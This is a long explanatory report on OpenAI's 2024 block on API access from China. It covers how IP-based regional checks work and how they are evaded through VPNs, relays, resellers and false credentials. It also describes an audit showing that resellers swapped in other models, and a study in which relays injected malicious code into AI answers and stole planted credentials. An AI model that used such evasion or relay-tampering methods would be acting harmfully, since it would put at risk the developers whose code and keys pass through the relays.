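# OpenAI's July 2024 block on API access from China and other unsupported regions

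## What OpenAI announced in June 2024, and the reasons given

In late June 2024, OpenAI emailed developers to warn them that, starting on 9 July, it would block requests to its models from places where it does not support its services. Those places include mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Most of the attention fell on China, where OpenAI had never offered ChatGPT but many start-ups had built products on its models.

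They did so through the API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. OpenAI charges for the API by use and identifies the paying account by a secret code, the API key, sent with each request. Someone who uses an app built this way may never learn that it runs on OpenAI's model. Brandom (2024), in *OpenAI Cuts Its Last and Most Important Link to China*, considered the API more important than the consumer products because it powers software that fills out forms, flags problems in a company's internal data and automates other work at scale. Chinese developers also used it to fine-tune their own AI applications and benchmark their research, according to The Guardian's *Chinese developers scramble as OpenAI blocks access in China*.

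OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its services, and any location not on the list is unsupported. OpenAI may block or suspend the accounts of customers who use its services in unsupported locations or offer them to others there. Two Chinese state media reports from the summer of 2024 differ on the list's length. Securities Times (2024) gave a count of 161 countries and regions in late June, while Global Times' *OpenAI's cut of China's access to its API service* (2024) gave 188 on 9 July. Neither count included mainland China.

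The list leaves out more countries than the headlines named. heise's *OpenAI warns Chinese* noted that Cuba, Venezuela and the Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine were also missing, and *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* added Syria. An account of the notice in June 2024 described Saudi Arabia as a notable absentee, but it was on the list by mid-2026. China, Hong Kong and Macau were still excluded then.

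### Restrictions from both sides

OpenAI left mainland China and Hong Kong off its list of supported regions when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it blocked visitors with Chinese IP addresses from the chatbot's website, Lu reports in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*. Access to the API was less restricted. By Lu's account, developers had reported over the previous year that they could call it from China without disguising their location, though the calls sometimes failed. Lu could not establish why OpenAI had left the API accessible. Chen reports in *Tech war* that developers needed proxies and servers abroad to reach it. The two accounts may be true of different developers at different times, and both agree that OpenAI's models were in regular use in China even though the company did not offer its services there.

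According to *Beijing state media warns against 'excessive hype' around A.I* (Gordon, 2023), the Chinese government had itself blocked ChatGPT's website by April 2023 and had reportedly told Tencent and Alibaba, two of the country's largest technology companies, not to offer access to the service. Lu cites a February 2023 Nikkei Asia report that names Tencent and Ant Group instead. The instructions to companies are known only from press reports, though anyone who tried the website could see that it was blocked.

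China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them jointly with six other national bodies. They govern generative AI offered to the public within China. Providers must keep their output within the state's content limits, which forbid, among other things, material that promotes the overthrow of the socialist system. Services able to sway public opinion must go through a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. One article lets the government act against services supplied from abroad that break the rules.

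The measures exempt companies and research institutions that use such models internally without offering them to the public. They therefore did not cover a Chinese firm that used OpenAI's API to sort its own documents, but they did cover a start-up that offered Chinese consumers an app based on ChatGPT. So before June 2024, much of the Chinese use of the API violated OpenAI's terms but not these particular Chinese rules.

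### The notice

OpenAI made no public announcement. The news came out through its emails, which began to arrive late on Monday 24 June. Baptista and Mo (2024) reported this for Reuters the next day in *Chinese AI firms woo OpenAI users as U.S. company plans API restrictions*. Recipients posted screenshots, and the Chinese press picked them up.

Slashdot's *OpenAI To Pull Plug on 'Unsupported' Nations Like China From July 9* (2024) reproduces OpenAI's message from a report in The Register. OpenAI wrote that its data showed API traffic from the recipient's organisation coming from "a region that OpenAI does not currently support". It said it would begin "additional measures" on 9 July to block traffic from unsupported regions, and that the customer would have to "access the service in a supported region" to keep using it.

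The email named no country, and reporters worked out who was affected by checking OpenAI's list of supported regions. Some coverage, such as Radio Free Asia's *OpenAI cuts off access to users in China, Hong Kong and Macau* (2024), wrongly said that OpenAI had told Chinese users it would block those three places. The email also did not specify which region the offending traffic had come from or which API key had carried it, which was a practical problem for organisations with several projects and keys. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who had to ask repeatedly before OpenAI's support staff pointed to China or Hong Kong.

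Some recipients did not understand why OpenAI had contacted them. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk (2024) collected posts from 24 June by one user who worked only from an American server and from Dnipro in Ukraine, and by another who knew of no use outside Spain and Switzerland. OpenAI supported access from all of these places.

It was also unclear how OpenAI would treat customers who did not comply. The email mentioned blocking traffic, which would stop requests from unsupported regions but leave the account open. The list quoted above threatens action against the account itself. In *Identifying API Keys with Traffic from Unsupported Regions*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer who had received the warning had changed their company's software to keep out such traffic and could only wait to see whether the account would stay open after 9 July.

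On 25 June an OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed the plan, saying in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) that the company was "taking additional steps to block API traffic" from regions it did not support. Reuters received the same statement, according to TechStory. The measure took effect on 9 July, about two weeks after the first emails. Global Times' *OpenAI ban expected to spur domestic Chinese LLM development despite short-term impact* (2024) reported that China's exclusion began that day.

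The "additional steps" OpenAI announced in the summer of 2024 set a date for enforcing a restriction it had until then applied lightly. Bloomberg described the move as the enforcement of an existing policy. OpenAI had no authorised API service in China to terminate, although headlines spoke of it "leaving" the country or ending its service there. Chinese users had reported bans on their ChatGPT accounts as early as April 2023, according to Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024). An industry insider told Securities Times that companies relying on the official API from China had always risked a sudden cut-off, and the developers who spoke to Lu similarly thought OpenAI had made a familiar barrier official.

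### What might have prompted it

OpenAI gave no reason beyond enforcing its list of supported regions. Bloomberg called the motive unclear, and The Guardian reported two weeks later that the company had still not elaborated. The explanations below all come from outsiders, and most are based on other events in May and June.

Press reports most often explained the block as OpenAI acting in anticipation of US government policy. On Friday 21 June, three days before the emails, the US Treasury issued a draft rule on American investment in Chinese technology. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2024), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, confirm that date, though Chinese reports give 22 June. Official publication followed on 5 July. *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2024), the draft rule, would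 require Americans to notify the government of some investments in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, and would ban others.

The draft rule's content does not match OpenAI's notice well, although the dates fit. The draft covered investment, and selling API access to a customer in Shenzhen is not an investment in that customer. It named only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, while OpenAI's notice also applied to Russia and Iran. It was still a proposal on 9 July, with public comment open until 4 August. OpenAI is also unlikely to have traced its traffic by region, drafted a warning and chosen a cut-off date over a single weekend, especially in response to a rule whose outline had been public since an executive order of August 2023.

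Lu points to other proposals that came much closer to OpenAI's business. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. In early May Reuters reported that the department was planning export controls on closed AI models, which their makers sell access to but do not release. A bill introduced the same month, the ENFORCE Act, would have given the department explicit power over exports of AI models. Together these gave OpenAI reason to expect that serving Chinese customers would become awkward, though none required it to block anyone that summer. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* similarly found no government action that forced the decision and called it "likely prophylactic". That is a reasonable guess, but no statement or document from OpenAI confirms it.

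Lu also suggests that OpenAI may have worried about Chinese companies using its models' answers to improve their own models, a practice known as distillation. *How OpenAI Leaving China Will Reshape the Country's AI Scene* (2024), a Bloomberg report published by TIME, noted that many local developers, particularly those short of money, preferred to train their systems with OpenAI's tools because the industry treated those tools as the benchmark.

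Lu cites the researcher Nicholas Carlini as evidence that such copying can be done cheaply. Carlini used the API to recover one layer of numbers from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. This did not reproduce the models' abilities, and Lu concedes that there was little evidence of foreign adversaries using attacks of this kind. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, also went on offering OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese customers through its Azure cloud service. Lu writes that these customers reported being able to use the models to train their own, which Microsoft said its terms forbade. Microsoft ran that business separately, so its choice does not reveal OpenAI's intentions, but if the block was meant chiefly to stop copying, Azure access left a large gap in it.

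**Misuse by state-linked groups.** OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (30 May 2024) described five campaigns that the company had cut off in the previous three months. Two were Russian, one was the Chinese network Spamouflage, one was Iranian, and one was run by the Israeli company STOIC. They had used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, translate texts and debug code. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an influence campaign spreads. In February, OpenAI and Microsoft had also identified five state-linked hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and OpenAI had closed their accounts.

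The Decoder took the July measure to be part of the same effort, and there is a striking overlap between these countries and those missing from the supported list. But OpenAI's report does not mention a regional block, and OpenAI had caught these users by investigating what they did with the models. The Israeli operation came from a supported country. People who run covert campaigns are also among those most likely to hide their location, so a block by location would mostly affect ordinary developers who had not hidden theirs.

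OpenAI took two public steps on security in the weeks before the emails. On 28 May its board formed a Safety and Security Committee, with recommendations due within 90 days (OpenAI, 2024). On 13 June OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, to the board and the committee (OpenAI, 2024). Securities Times reported speculation in the Chinese industry that the appointment and the block were connected. The emails went out eleven days after the appointment, but the committee's recommendations were not due until late August, and nothing on record ties Nakasone to the decision.

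Commentators later cited a break-in at OpenAI as another reason for the block. Early in 2023, a hacker entered an internal company forum and took details of employees' discussions about its technology. The New York Times revealed this on 4 July 2024, ten days after the emails went out, so the publicity cannot have prompted them. According to Lu, OpenAI's executives had long known of the breach but had not promptly told the public or law enforcement, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign state. Blocking customers' API traffic would not protect an internal forum.

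Analysts quoted by Global Times also suggested that China was costly to serve because of its rules on data leaving the country, and that OpenAI wanted to save scarce computing power for training its next model. The only support given for the second idea was that some users had been getting shorter answers from ChatGPT. An industry insider told Chen that the Chinese start-ups were paying customers whose revenue OpenAI would lose, which counts against any purely commercial motive.

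## How a regional block works, and where it leaks

From 9 July 2024, OpenAI had to decide whether each API request came from a supported region. The API key shows only who will pay. OpenAI can infer the location from the sender's IP address, a number that identifies a machine or network on the internet and that OpenAI's servers use to send back the answer.

To block a region, a provider looks up the sender's IP address in a commercial database, because the address itself doesn't specify a country. Registries allocate addresses in blocks to network operators, and the databases match each block to a place by combining the registration records with network measurements. The provider then checks the country against its supported list. It sends requests from supported countries to the model and returns an error message for the rest.

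The lookup takes little enough time and computing power to run on every request, but the databases contain mistakes, for instance when an operator has moved a block of addresses to another country. Such mistakes, or someone in China using a stolen key, could explain some of the puzzling warnings of June 2024, such as the one sent to a user who knew of no use outside Spain and Switzerland.

A more basic limit is that OpenAI receives the IP address of the last machine to forward the request, which is often not the user's. Suppose a company in Singapore runs a translation app with customers in Shanghai. If the app on a customer's phone calls OpenAI directly, OpenAI receives a Chinese address. If the phone calls the company's server in Singapore, and that server calls OpenAI, the address is Singaporean and the request need not reveal the phone in Shanghai. Developers usually route requests through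 a server anyway, because a key stored on customers' phones is easy to steal.

### The warning on OpenAI's forum

OpenAI's support staff eventually pointed to China or Hong Kong as the reason for the developer's warning. But the developer used several API keys for different projects, and OpenAI did not seem to offer a way to tell which key had triggered it. According to The Decoder, the source appeared to be an app on Cloudflare Workers that made up about 5 percent of the traffic.

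Cloudflare has servers in cities around the world, and its Workers service generally runs a developer's code on one near the app's user. A customer in or near Hong Kong could therefore trigger a call to OpenAI from a Hong Kong address, even if the developer's company and its other servers were on another continent. That would explain why a developer with no presence in China received the warning, though the thread did not settle it.

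OpenAI could see the address each request came from but did not know the developer's customers, while the developer did not know which requests OpenAI had flagged. To comply, the developer had to check the locations of the app's own users, and that check can also miss people who connect through an intermediary in a supported region.

### Routes around the check

People in China can also hide their location with a VPN or proxy that forwards their traffic through a machine elsewhere. An API provider can block IP addresses known to belong to these services. But many VPNs run in commercial data centres, as do ordinary developers' servers, so blocking all data-centre addresses would shut out many of the provider's customers. Residential proxies, which send traffic through household internet connections, are even harder to detect.

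Eligible Chinese customers could still legitimately use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service. Their requests went to Microsoft, so OpenAI's check on its own API did not apply.

An unofficial reseller holds one or more accounts with OpenAI, gives its customers keys of its own making, and forwards their requests through its server. Press reports and security researchers call these servers relays or "transfer stations". OpenAI receives the reseller's OpenAI key and the server's address, both of which can look normal. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the trade, points out that OpenAI takes the many users sharing a key for a single caller, so if one of them misuses the model, OpenAI can only act against the whole key.

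The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement bars customers from reselling or leasing access to their accounts and from buying, selling or transferring API keys. It lets customers build OpenAI's models into their own applications and offer those to the public, and makes them responsible for what their users do. Whether a service is a permitted app or a forbidden resale depends on what the end user gets, which OpenAI can't determine from an IP address.

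Resellers also compete on price. Huxiu puts the cost of access from pooled accounts at 5 to 30 percent of the official rate. The pools draw on stolen and leaked accounts and on subscriptions bought during promotions. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* describes a similar discount on models from Anthropic, an OpenAI rival. These discounts would give many customers a reason to use a reseller even if OpenAI lifted its regional block.

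### What resellers deliver

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined what these customers receive. They first looked for resellers, which they call "shadow APIs", in code published with papers accepted in 2024 at two AI conferences, ICLR and ACL. Among 2,113 papers with public code, they found 92 projects that used a language model through an API, and 21 of these sent requests to an unofficial reseller. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that called the same resellers, and repeated the search with each new reseller until they found no more.

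The search found 17 resellers and 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers, and most of the authors worked at institutions in places such as China where access to some models is restricted. Both conferences where the search started had chosen their papers before July 2024. Unless the authors changed their code afterwards, researchers were already using resellers before OpenAI began to enforce its block.

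The 187 papers are not a count of people evading a regional block, because people use resellers for other reasons too. Zhang and colleagues name high prices and payment barriers. The resellers they tested also sold models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models people in China can use without a foreign relay.

The team chose three of the 17 resellers because they were popular, were open to the public and offered a wide choice of models. They bought access to the same eight OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models from each reseller, which gave them 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model sold by one reseller). They tested these endpoints between September and December 2025 and compared the results with those from the makers' official APIs.

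One test checked whether resellers were supplying the models they advertised. A fingerprinting program sent each endpoint a set of questions and measured how closely the answers resembled those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was a model other than the one advertised. One reseller charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o mini, but its answers most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download for free.

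In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a larger or newer relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 when the customer had ordered GPT-5 mini. These four don't look like fraud, because a reseller would gain nothing obvious from that swap.

The fingerprints can also be wrong. At two resellers, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model. Yet both scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition math problems. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is much smaller than they would expect, and suggest that a substitute can score about as well as the advertised model on standard tests. That seems unlikely here, because Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size to GLM-4-9B, solved 3.33% of the same problems. Either the fingerprint was wrong or the resellers switched models between tests.

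In a trial on six endpoints whose true models the team knew, the program was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3% of the time. Error is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 11 failures, though any one of them could be a false positive.

The largest drop in quality was in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the fingerprinting program identified all three resellers' endpoints as that model. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through each reseller. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers had reduced or turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning to save money. The three resellers' scores were within one percentage point of each other, which suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or setting, but the tests could not identify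 it.

These results apply to three resellers over four months, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend them to the other 14. The market also changes quickly, and four of the 17 resellers had closed by the time the team finished the paper. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, so a customer who received the wrong model would have had little chance of redress.

### Counting the relays

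Research papers cover only a small part of the trade. In 2026 Team Cymru, an American company that analyses internet traffic, tried to count the relay servers. It confirmed 10,867 over eight days of scanning, and its count later grew to more than 80,000. The increase may reflect longer scanning as well as new relays. News coverage gives both totals, and Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, explains that they come from the same research.

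Neither number measures how many people use the relays or how much of the traffic goes to OpenAI. One server may carry the traffic of a handful of friends or of thousands of customers. Almost all of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two related open-source programs, the older of which is named after Anthropic's model Claude.

The researchers also looked at traffic into one cluster of 304 relays, hosted on space rented from a few companies in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to it, sending about 14 terabytes and receiving more than 7. An AI company that checked the relays' location would have found them in a supported country. Team Cymru could trace the traffic to China and Hong Kong because it had data on connections into the relays, which an AI company does not get from the requests it receives.

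Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading 58 times as much data as they downloaded. That ratio could fit large-scale automated use, but the researchers could not read the requests or the answers and did not draw a firm conclusion. They gave the relays' addresses to the affected AI companies.

A company can block the addresses on such a list, but operators can move their relays to new ones. Team Cymru found the relays on 457 networks, none of which hosted more than about 11 percent of them, so pressure on one hosting company would remove only a small share. Some large users also prepare for blocks. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a warning from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes Chinese AI companies that spread their requests over official APIs, cloud providers, aggregators and transfer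 stations, using software that automatically switches to another route when one closes.

### Checks that do not depend on location

In 2025, OpenAI introduced identity verification for organisations that use its API. Such a check ties an account to a person or organisation, so it can reveal things that an IP address cannot, such as one customer behind many accounts. It protects less well against a genuine customer who passes the check and then resells access. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that buyers can also get around it through brokers who create false credentials.

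The Chinese government can act against sellers and buyers inside China with whom OpenAI has no contract, and it has its own reasons to dislike the trade. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, reported in June that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had cautioned developers about privacy breaches and illicit data trading on relay platforms.

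Whoever runs a relay can read everything that passes through it. Tom's Hardware notes that AI coding tools routinely send the model a company's source code and details of its login systems, so a developer who uses an unvetted relay exposes both to the relay's operator. *Your Agent Is Mine*, a study cited by Huxiu, tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code into the answers, 17 tried to take cloud-service credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency.

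OpenAI's latest measure, in its *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November. It requires anyone who operates a "model-access intermediary platform" or similar service to get OpenAI's review and approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. A company does not need approval merely because it uses a model to power features of its own app.

The rule covers model routers and AI gateways, services that let a developer reach models from several companies through one connection. Many operate openly. Zhang and colleagues excluded OpenRouter, a well-known example, from their audit because it discloses where it sends requests. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), approved services must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and coordinate enforcement. Huxiu interprets coordinated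 enforcement to mean that a user banned by one approved service is not allowed to simply move to another.

Huxiu also describes an optional identifier, SafetyID, that an intermediary can attach to requests so that OpenAI can tell one end user from another without learning who they are. OpenAI could then suspend one abusive user without cutting off the intermediary's other customers. The identifier alone would not show where a user is, so OpenAI would have to rely on the intermediary, which receives the user's own IP address and perhaps payment details.

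This arrangement suits some intermediaries better than others. Huxiu's main example is b.ai, a relay service that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched in May 2026. It had more than two million users by early July and handled as many as 18.69 billion tokens in a day. Sun promotes anonymous payment and blockchain logins, which make it hard for b.ai to investigate its users. Huxiu expects b.ai to need a major redesign or to give up OpenAI's models.

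The November rule changes less for resellers who hide. OpenAI's contract already forbade them to resell access, and someone who runs a relay on stolen accounts will not apply for approval. OpenAI still has to find these relays through unusual patterns of use, payment records or lists such as Team Cymru's. Three days after the rule took effect, *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) described a network of resellers selling access to leading American models in China.

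## How Chinese developers and AI companies responded

Start-ups that had built their whole product on OpenAI's models had the most to lose when the block took effect on 9 July 2024. Chinese commentators call such products "wrappers", meaning that the start-up supplies only an app and some instructions for OpenAI's model. Some of these companies had told customers that the model was their own, according to the head of a Chinese AI service provider quoted by Zhao (2024) in *断供加快自研!OpenAI限制中国用户访问,中国AI接受真正考验*, a report for the Chinese edition of the state newspaper Global Times. The block threatened to interrupt these companies' service and reveal to customers that the model was OpenAI's.

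Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China* predicted limited damage inside China. China's registration rules had already led many companies that relied on OpenAI to run their products on overseas sites, whose requests could still pass OpenAI's location check.

### What switching involved

Chinese AI companies had copied the format of OpenAI's API so that developers could switch with few changes to their code. In its guide *OpenAI Model Migration (Relocation Plan)*, Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese start-ups, told developers to keep using OpenAI's software library and change the API key, the request address and the model name. Two other start-ups, Moonshot AI and Baichuan, advertised a switch in as little as five minutes.

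Connecting an app to a new model may have been that quick, but adapting the rest of the product took longer. Developers write prompts, the instructions an app sends along with a user's request, by trial and error on a particular model. Another model may follow the same prompt less well or lay out its answer differently, so developers have to revise their prompts and retest the app. 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, promised to help with this work. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, charged for such help, Dong reported for the news site TechNode.

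Apps that search a company's documents store each one as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for the documents closest to a user's question. Developers of these apps who changed embedding models also had to convert every document again, because embeddings from different models are not comparable even when their lengths match. Zhipu's embeddings were also shorter, with 1,024 numbers for each text compared with 1,536 or more from OpenAI's standard models. Start-ups that had fine-tuned an OpenAI model could not move it to another provider, because OpenAI keeps the weights.

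Zhu Rongsheng, a security researcher at Tsinghua University, told Global Times that these adjustments would raise companies' costs and might lose them customers. Gelonghui's *7月9日執行!OpenAI停止不支持國家API,國內大模型將迎新機遇*, a Chinese financial news report, also said start-ups were under time pressure because they had two weeks to adjust.

### What developers did

For *As OpenAI blocks China, developers scramble to keep GPT access through VPNs*, Jiang interviewed seven affected developers on 10 July, the first full day of the block in China. They worked in cities including Guangzhou, Chengdu and Dalian, and were still using OpenAI's models through VPNs and third-party services while they considered domestic models. They withheld their names because the legal status of VPNs and foreign AI in mainland China is unclear. In a test that day, the newspaper also reached OpenAI through a Chinese VPN service that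 advertised access to ChatGPT.

The seven interviews show that the block did not force every developer to switch away from OpenAI, but they are too few to establish how many did. Lu found that developers on social media doubted Chinese models could replace OpenAI's right away. Many had put up with VPNs, paid intermediaries and unreliable connections even though domestic models were easy to get, which Lu takes as a sign of how much better they thought OpenAI's models were. The Chinese technology outlet Leitech estimated that domestic models could replace GPT in 80 percent of common uses, but Lu could not find out how it arrived at the figure.

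On 25 June Microsoft published step-by-step instructions on the Chinese messaging app WeChat for moving from OpenAI's API to its own Azure service. Customers had to apply with their company's details or a work email address, which suited established businesses better than hobbyists.

### The offers to OpenAI's users

Zhipu was the first Chinese company to react, with what it called a "special house-moving plan", according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI’s ban on Chinese access to ChatGPT to spur growth* (2024). By 26 June nearly ten other model developers had promised migration services at a discount, Dou (2024), in *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*, reported. uSMART's *AI概念股捲土重來!OpenAI斷供,國產“平替”們集體開卷*, a Hong Kong broker's market report, also lists an offer from Skywork, another Chinese developer. The main offers from those two days were:

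| Company | Free use or discount | Conditions and extra help | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | 150 million tokens: 50 million for GLM-4 and 100 million for GLM-4-Air | Heavy users could get free tokens equal to their OpenAI use; training and technical support | Zhipu AI |
| Skywork | 150 million tokens | For developers who migrated | uSMART |
| Tencent Cloud | 100 million tokens for Hunyuan | For business customers new to the service, until 31 July; free migration tools | Zhao |
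| Baidu | 50 million tokens for ERNIE 3.5, plus an amount matching past OpenAI use | For new business customers, until 25 July | Pandaily |
| SenseTime | 50 million tokens | Help with migration | TIME, The Guardian |
| Alibaba Cloud | 22 million tokens | Help with migration | Dou |
| Baichuan | 10 million tokens | Technical support | TIME, South China Morning Post |
| 01.AI | Credit of 100 yuan and a 50% bonus on prepayments | Help with adapting prompts | Pandaily |
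| MiniMax | Free use of its abab 6.5s model | Technical support | Pandaily |
| SiliconFlow | Several small open-weight models free permanently; 20 million tokens | Tokens for new users only | Pandaily |

Reports differ on the size of 01.AI's discount. Pandaily and *US firm's AI tech ban set to inspire homegrown innovation* (Fan and Cheng, 2024), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, describe the offer as a half-price plan, while uSMART uses a name that means 80 percent off. The bonus on prepayments was equivalent to a discount of one third, since a customer who paid 100 yuan received 150 yuan of credit.

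### What the discounts were worth

Alibaba charged 0.004 yuan per 1,000 tokens for Qwen-plus, one of its main models. OpenAI's list price for the original GPT-4 was 54 times as much, at $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens, or 0.216 yuan at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. TMTPost's *Baidu First Offers Free Flagship AI Model* reports Alibaba's claim that Qwen-plus was a fifth of GPT-4's price, which understates the gap by a factor of about ten.

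A second figure gives almost the same result. In May 2024, Pandaily's *Tongyi Qianwen’s Flagship Model Qwen-Long Announces A 97% Price Reduction* reported that another Alibaba model cost 0.0005 yuan, about 1/400 of GPT-4's price. That implies a GPT-4 price of about 0.2 yuan, 50 times that of Qwen-plus. "One fifth" may be a mistake for "one fiftieth".

The original GPT-4 was an expensive choice by then, however. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May, cost $0.005 per 1,000 input tokens, nine times as much as Qwen-plus. OpenAI's cheap model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, cost $0.0005, or 0.0036 yuan. A start-up using it would have paid slightly more for input after moving to Qwen-plus, though some other Chinese models were cheaper.

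The free tokens were worth little at such prices. Alibaba's 22 million tokens were worth 88 yuan, about $12, if a developer used them all for Qwen-plus input. That was enough to test a model but not to run a busy app for long. Zhipu's and Baidu's promises to match past OpenAI use could be worth far more to a large customer.

Chinese companies were already cutting prices before OpenAI's notice. In May, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its top Doubao model at 0.0008 yuan per 1,000 tokens, according to *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024). Alibaba followed with cuts of up to 97 percent, and hours later Baidu made two of its lighter models free to business users. Baidu's June offer to OpenAI's customers included free use of the same two models and added free access to its flagship model.

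### The claim that the block would help Chinese AI

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company Qihoo 360, wrote on 26 June that OpenAI's withdrawal would "only accelerate" the growth of China's industry. Qihoo 360 had its own language model, and its shares rose 6.9 percent that day. Zhang (2024) argued in *OpenAI's closed door boost to local LLM developers*, a commentary in the state-run China Daily, that OpenAI was giving up a large market and that more start-ups would now choose domestic models. Pan Helin, a Zhejiang University researcher who sits on a government technology committee, called the block good for China's self-reliance.

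Some observers abroad partly agreed. Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University, told The Guardian that the block was a short-term shock but might give Chinese models a real test. Bernard Leong, head of the Singapore company Dorje AI, expected a "bloodbath" that only the biggest Chinese developers would survive. That would help those companies, but not necessarily the whole industry.

Others thought the loss of OpenAI's tools would hold Chinese developers back. You Chuanman, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, told Bloomberg that leading Chinese models would benefit, but that developers would find it harder to use the most advanced algorithms. Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the Chinese company iFlytek, admitted to a gap in an interview quoted by Global Times. iFlytek compared its newest model with GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released in November 2023.

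The companies do not appear to have published how many customers moved, which would be the easiest way to check Zhou's prediction. Lu had heard little from customers when the offers went out. DingTalk, a Chinese workplace app, announced on 26 June that it would support all language models and had already integrated seven domestic ones. Integrating seven models takes more than a day, so that work must have started before OpenAI's emails.

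Chinese models improved and spread over the next two years. Many were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. According to *More, Better Open Source Options*, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, released in September 2024, beat Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 on seven of 14 tests. But its predecessor, Qwen 2, had already topped a widely followed ranking of open models in late June, before the block took effect.

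Much of the later growth in the use of Chinese models came from users whom OpenAI had never blocked. On the model router OpenRouter, Chinese models accounted for 4.5 percent of the tokens used by American companies in the first half of 2025. *US companies switch from OpenAI to Chinese AI models* (Hüseynzadə, 2026) reported in July that the share had exceeded 30 percent every week since 8 February 2026. OpenRouter's customers could choose freely between American and Chinese models, though they are not a representative sample of American companies.

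Price drove many of these decisions. The American start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 after its Anthropic bill exceeded its payroll. Its founder told WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* that the new model was ten times cheaper. The block may still have contributed indirectly, if Chinese companies used the revenue or experience they gained from former OpenAI customers to build better models.

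Zhipu, now known abroad as Z.ai, listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. It raised $558 million at a valuation of $7.1 billion, according to *GLM-5*, an article on the model the company released soon afterwards. The listing is evidence that investors believed in the business eighteen months after the block, but not of how much of that business came from OpenAI's former users.

### Other explanations

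The price war would have drawn developers to Chinese models even without OpenAI's block, though perhaps slowly. Fang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *中国大语言模型启动价格战,推动人工智能加速上云*, an August report for the research firm Gartner, noted that several Chinese companies had cut their API prices by more than 90 percent. But they expected the cuts to have very little short-term effect on business customers, who had few ways to deploy the models and were only beginning to adopt the technology.

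The Chinese government was also pushing developers towards domestic models. Shanghai and Shenzhen had adopted plans to support AI in 2023. Around the time of OpenAI's block, China's internet regulator publicly named agents who offered unauthorised access to ChatGPT, according to the South China Morning Post. Developers who switched to domestic models that summer might have been responding to government pressure as much as to OpenAI's block.

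A shortage of chips limited how many new customers the Chinese companies could serve. In the week of the offers, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were telling heavy corporate users to wait in line, according to a report by The Information cited in *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services* (Lim, 2024). If the report was right, Alibaba and Baidu were advertising to OpenAI's customers while struggling to serve their existing ones. ByteDance declined to comment on "market rumors", and Alibaba and Baidu did not respond.

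Chinese companies could separate these causes using their own records. A larger jump in new API accounts after 25 June than in the weeks after the May price cuts would suggest that OpenAI's notice was the cause, especially if the new customers brought code written for OpenAI's API. The companies would also need to check whether those customers stayed after the free tokens ran out.

Comparing Hong Kong with Singapore would also help show whether the block led developers to adopt Chinese models. OpenAI's block covered Hong Kong but not Singapore, and mainland China's rules on generative AI did not apply in either place. If developers in Hong Kong adopted Chinese models faster than those in Singapore after July 2024, and the two groups had been adopting them at similar rates before, the block would be a likely reason.

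## Whether blocking API access protects anything, and what US law requires

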